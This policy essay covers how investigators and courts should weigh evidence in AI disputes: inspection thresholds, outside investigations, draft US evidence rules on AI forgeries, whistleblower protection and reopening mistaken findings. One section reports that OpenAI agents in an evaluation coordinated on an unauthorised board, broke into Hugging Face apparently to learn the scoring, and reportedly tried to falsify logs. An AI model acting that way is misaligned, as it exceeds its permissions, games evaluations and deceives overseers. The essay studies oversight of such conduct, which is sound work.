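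The evidence required should depend on how intrusive the next step is. A single leak seems enough to justify an order to preserve records and a demand for an explanation within ten days, since neither burdens an innocent laboratory much. Entry to a data centre should normally require further evidence that the leaker could not have supplied, such as power records, a cloud provider's bills or a failure to prove that a committed log is intact. An unexplained refusal to answer could also count. The council could make an exception if the alleged danger is severe and the evidence is likely to disappear.

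### Outside investigators and the Hugging Face break-in

A dispute in the summer of 2026 showed how outside examination works without a treaty. In July, OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face during an evaluation. Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion several days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, according to OpenAI's August technical report.

Some people did not believe the company even though it was accusing itself. Wilkins (2026), in *Suspicion Grows About OpenAI's Tale About Its Rogue Hacker AI*, saw the account as a scare tactic to manipulate public opinion. He cited John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, who recalled that in 2019 OpenAI had described its model GPT-2 as too dangerous to release. Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company later that year. Thickstun argued that when a company calls its system dangerous, investors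 also take it to be powerful.

That motive was a good reason to check the story, but not evidence that it was false. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, seemed to support OpenAI's account, although he wrote while the investigation was ongoing. A confession needs independent support when the party making it might benefit from being believed.

OpenAI and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published reports on 26 August. METR is a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research studies how to keep control of AI systems that may not follow instructions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents mainly wanted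 to understand how the evaluation was scored.

METR must have used the agents' messages to reach those totals and their recorded reasoning to judge their motive. OpenAI had run the evaluation, so the outside investigators depended on its cooperation for much of this material. Even an honest and skilful investigator can miss a record that the company holds back, so it matters a great deal whether the investigators could search everything themselves or received only what OpenAI selected.

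Under Chemical Weapons Convention procedures, the inspectors' final report must state the facts and assess the access and cooperation they received. An outside report on an AI company could likewise list the records the investigators requested and those the company refused to provide or could not find, and state whether the company could veto any part of the text. Readers could then judge how much to trust a finding of "no evidence".

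The agents had also reportedly tried to falsify logs, so even full access to OpenAI's systems might not have produced an accurate account. Hugging Face's servers were a better check, because OpenAI's staff did not control them or what they recorded. Together with Hugging Face's earlier disclosure, the outside reports make it very hard to believe that OpenAI invented the break-in. They are weaker evidence that the company left out nothing embarrassing.

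A secret training run would have no victim to report it, and the accused company would choose the investigators and control nearly everything they saw, unless a regulator or treaty gave someone else those powers. The draft treaty requires both sides to approve the inspectors, which would stop the accused from picking a friendly team but could let it delay the inspection by rejecting candidates. To prevent that delay, the agency and each country would have to agree on a list of inspectors before any dispute.

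### How certain a finding has to be

In American federal courts, Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets a low standard for authenticating a document. The party offering it needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the party claims. Testimony from a witness who recognises the document is usually enough, but the jury can still decide that the document is fake.

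The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), a panel of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to these rules, has prepared a stricter test for suspected AI fakes. Under its working draft of Rule 901(c), a laboratory that called a leaked memo an AI forgery would need enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication, such as records showing that the supposed author had left the company before the memo's date. The accuser would then have to convince the judge that the memo was more likely than not authentic. Testimony from someone who recognised the memo would no longer normally be enough.

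This two-step test deals sensibly with both kinds of error. A guilty laboratory could not exclude a genuine memo just by saying that anyone can fake one now, and an accuser could not rely on a dubious memo once real evidence against it had appeared. The committee adds in its draft note that judges can already stop lawyers from telling jurors that nothing can be trusted, and cites a case in which a court set aside a judgment for the defence because the defence lawyer had claimed without any basis that the other side's videos were "manufactured".

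However, the draft applies only to items that someone may have fabricated with generative AI, so a memo that a forger typed by hand would face the old, lower standard. A forged document does the same harm whichever tool the forger used, and the accused often won't be able to tell which one it was. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules is considering whether the rule should cover other kinds of AI, but that change would still leave out documents forged without AI.

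A separate proposal, Rule 707, concerns evidence that everyone agrees came from an AI system. It would matter if an accuser offered an AI-text detector's score as proof that a company's denial was machine-written, or if a laboratory offered one against a leaked memo. Under the revised draft, whoever offered the score would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the detector reliably produced it. The judge would consider whether anyone had validated the detector in similar circumstances and whether independent evaluators had access to it. A detector with an excellent record on news articles might well fail that test for confidential technical reports.

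Neither rule was in force in late November 2026. Rule 707 was open for public comment from August 2025 to February 2026, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. In June, the committee above the advisory committee sent it back for more study. The advisory committee is keeping Rule 901(c) in reserve and has not published it for comment. It heard from outside experts on both drafts at a meeting in Boston on 15 October and appears split, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026).

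The main argument for waiting is that judges have seen few such cases. Only 15 of 931 judges who answered a survey had dealt with a claim that evidence was a deepfake. But that figure excludes fakes that nobody challenged, and technology companies expect the problem to grow. N+'s *OpenAI y Meta Advierten al Poder Judicial de EUA Sobre el Riesgo* reports that Shira Anderson, a policy adviser at OpenAI, told a meeting in Boston that she did not think there would be a scientific way to detect AI-generated images in future.

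An AI investigator can give a graded answer about a document, whereas a court has to admit or exclude it. The investigator should grade authorship, integrity, truth and meaning separately. For example, the memo might be very likely authentic while the evidence that the laboratory broke the rule remains weak. US intelligence agencies already follow a directive that defines "very unlikely" as 5 to 20 per cent, "likely" as 55 to 80 and "very likely" as 80 to 95. In the invented example, the probability of guilt after a single leak, either genuine or an expensive forgery, was 17 per cent, which is "very unlikely" on that scale even though the leak looked convincing.

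The investigator should also report what the finding does not cover. For example, the nuclear inspectors rejected only the specific allegations in the Niger papers and did not rule out other evidence about Iraq.

### False reports and mistaken findings

Some forgers deserve punishment. In *Mendones v. Cushman and Wakefield*, a California court found that the plaintiffs had submitted AI-altered evidence, and it dismissed their case permanently. Blakes' *When The Evidence Is The Suspect* (2026) reports that in one video, the judge noticed robotic expressions and lips that did not match the words. The judge had "lingering suspicions" about many other exhibits but lacked the time, money and expertise to investigate them all. A severe penalty makes sense for a court that cannot rely on catching every fake.

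The parties in *Mendones* were named and had a lawsuit to lose, unlike a foreign intelligence service that posts a forged memo through an anonymous account. A penalty for false submissions would therefore mostly threaten people whom investigators can identify. Many would be honest employees who had misread a test result or passed on a document someone else had forged. A junior engineer who could be prosecuted for being wrong might reasonably keep quiet about a real breach.

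Under the EU's whistleblower directive, as AIWI explains, a whistleblower needs only "reasonable grounds to believe" that the information was true when they reported it, and keeps their protection if it turns out to be false. The directive also requires governments to penalise people who knowingly report false information. This is a better rule than the draft treaty's "in good faith", because it sets out the standard an insider must meet and makes clear that anyone who knowingly plants a false document faces a penalty.

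Governments should face a stricter rule than individuals because they have analysts who can test a document before presenting it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the council reviews every challenge inspection afterwards and asks whether the accuser abused its right to request one. If so, it considers whether the accuser should bear some of the cost. That payment would be small compared with the benefit of delaying a rival's most important project by three months. It would be a better deterrent to let a laboratory's work continue until at least one independent check supports the accusation, because a forged document alone would then cause no delay.

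False claims that evidence is forged also need a remedy. In the Canadian case *R. v. Flett*, also described by Blakes, the accused claimed that videos of them with a handgun might be deepfakes. The court held that the accused had merely raised the "spectre of AI", and it relied partly on testimony that the people in the videos looked as the accused had when police arrested them. A regulator could go further and treat a laboratory's knowingly false claim of forgery as a separate offence, because otherwise the laboratory would risk nothing by making one.

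Investigators will sometimes reach the wrong answer, so they need a way to reopen a case. The International Court of Justice lets a party seek revision of a judgment after discovering a decisive fact previously unknown to both the party and the court. The party must apply within six months of the discovery and within ten years of the judgment. An AI tribunal could adopt the six-month limit, but ten years would be too short for some forgeries. For example, the Soviet papers on the Korean germ-warfare charge appeared almost 46 years after the campaign began.

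A correction should reach everyone who received the original finding, and it should end any sanctions that rested on the mistake. The same right to reopen a case should apply when investigators wrongly dismissed a leak as fake. This is possible only if someone kept the original file, its hash and the record of who handled it, even though the first examiners were sure the leak was worthless.
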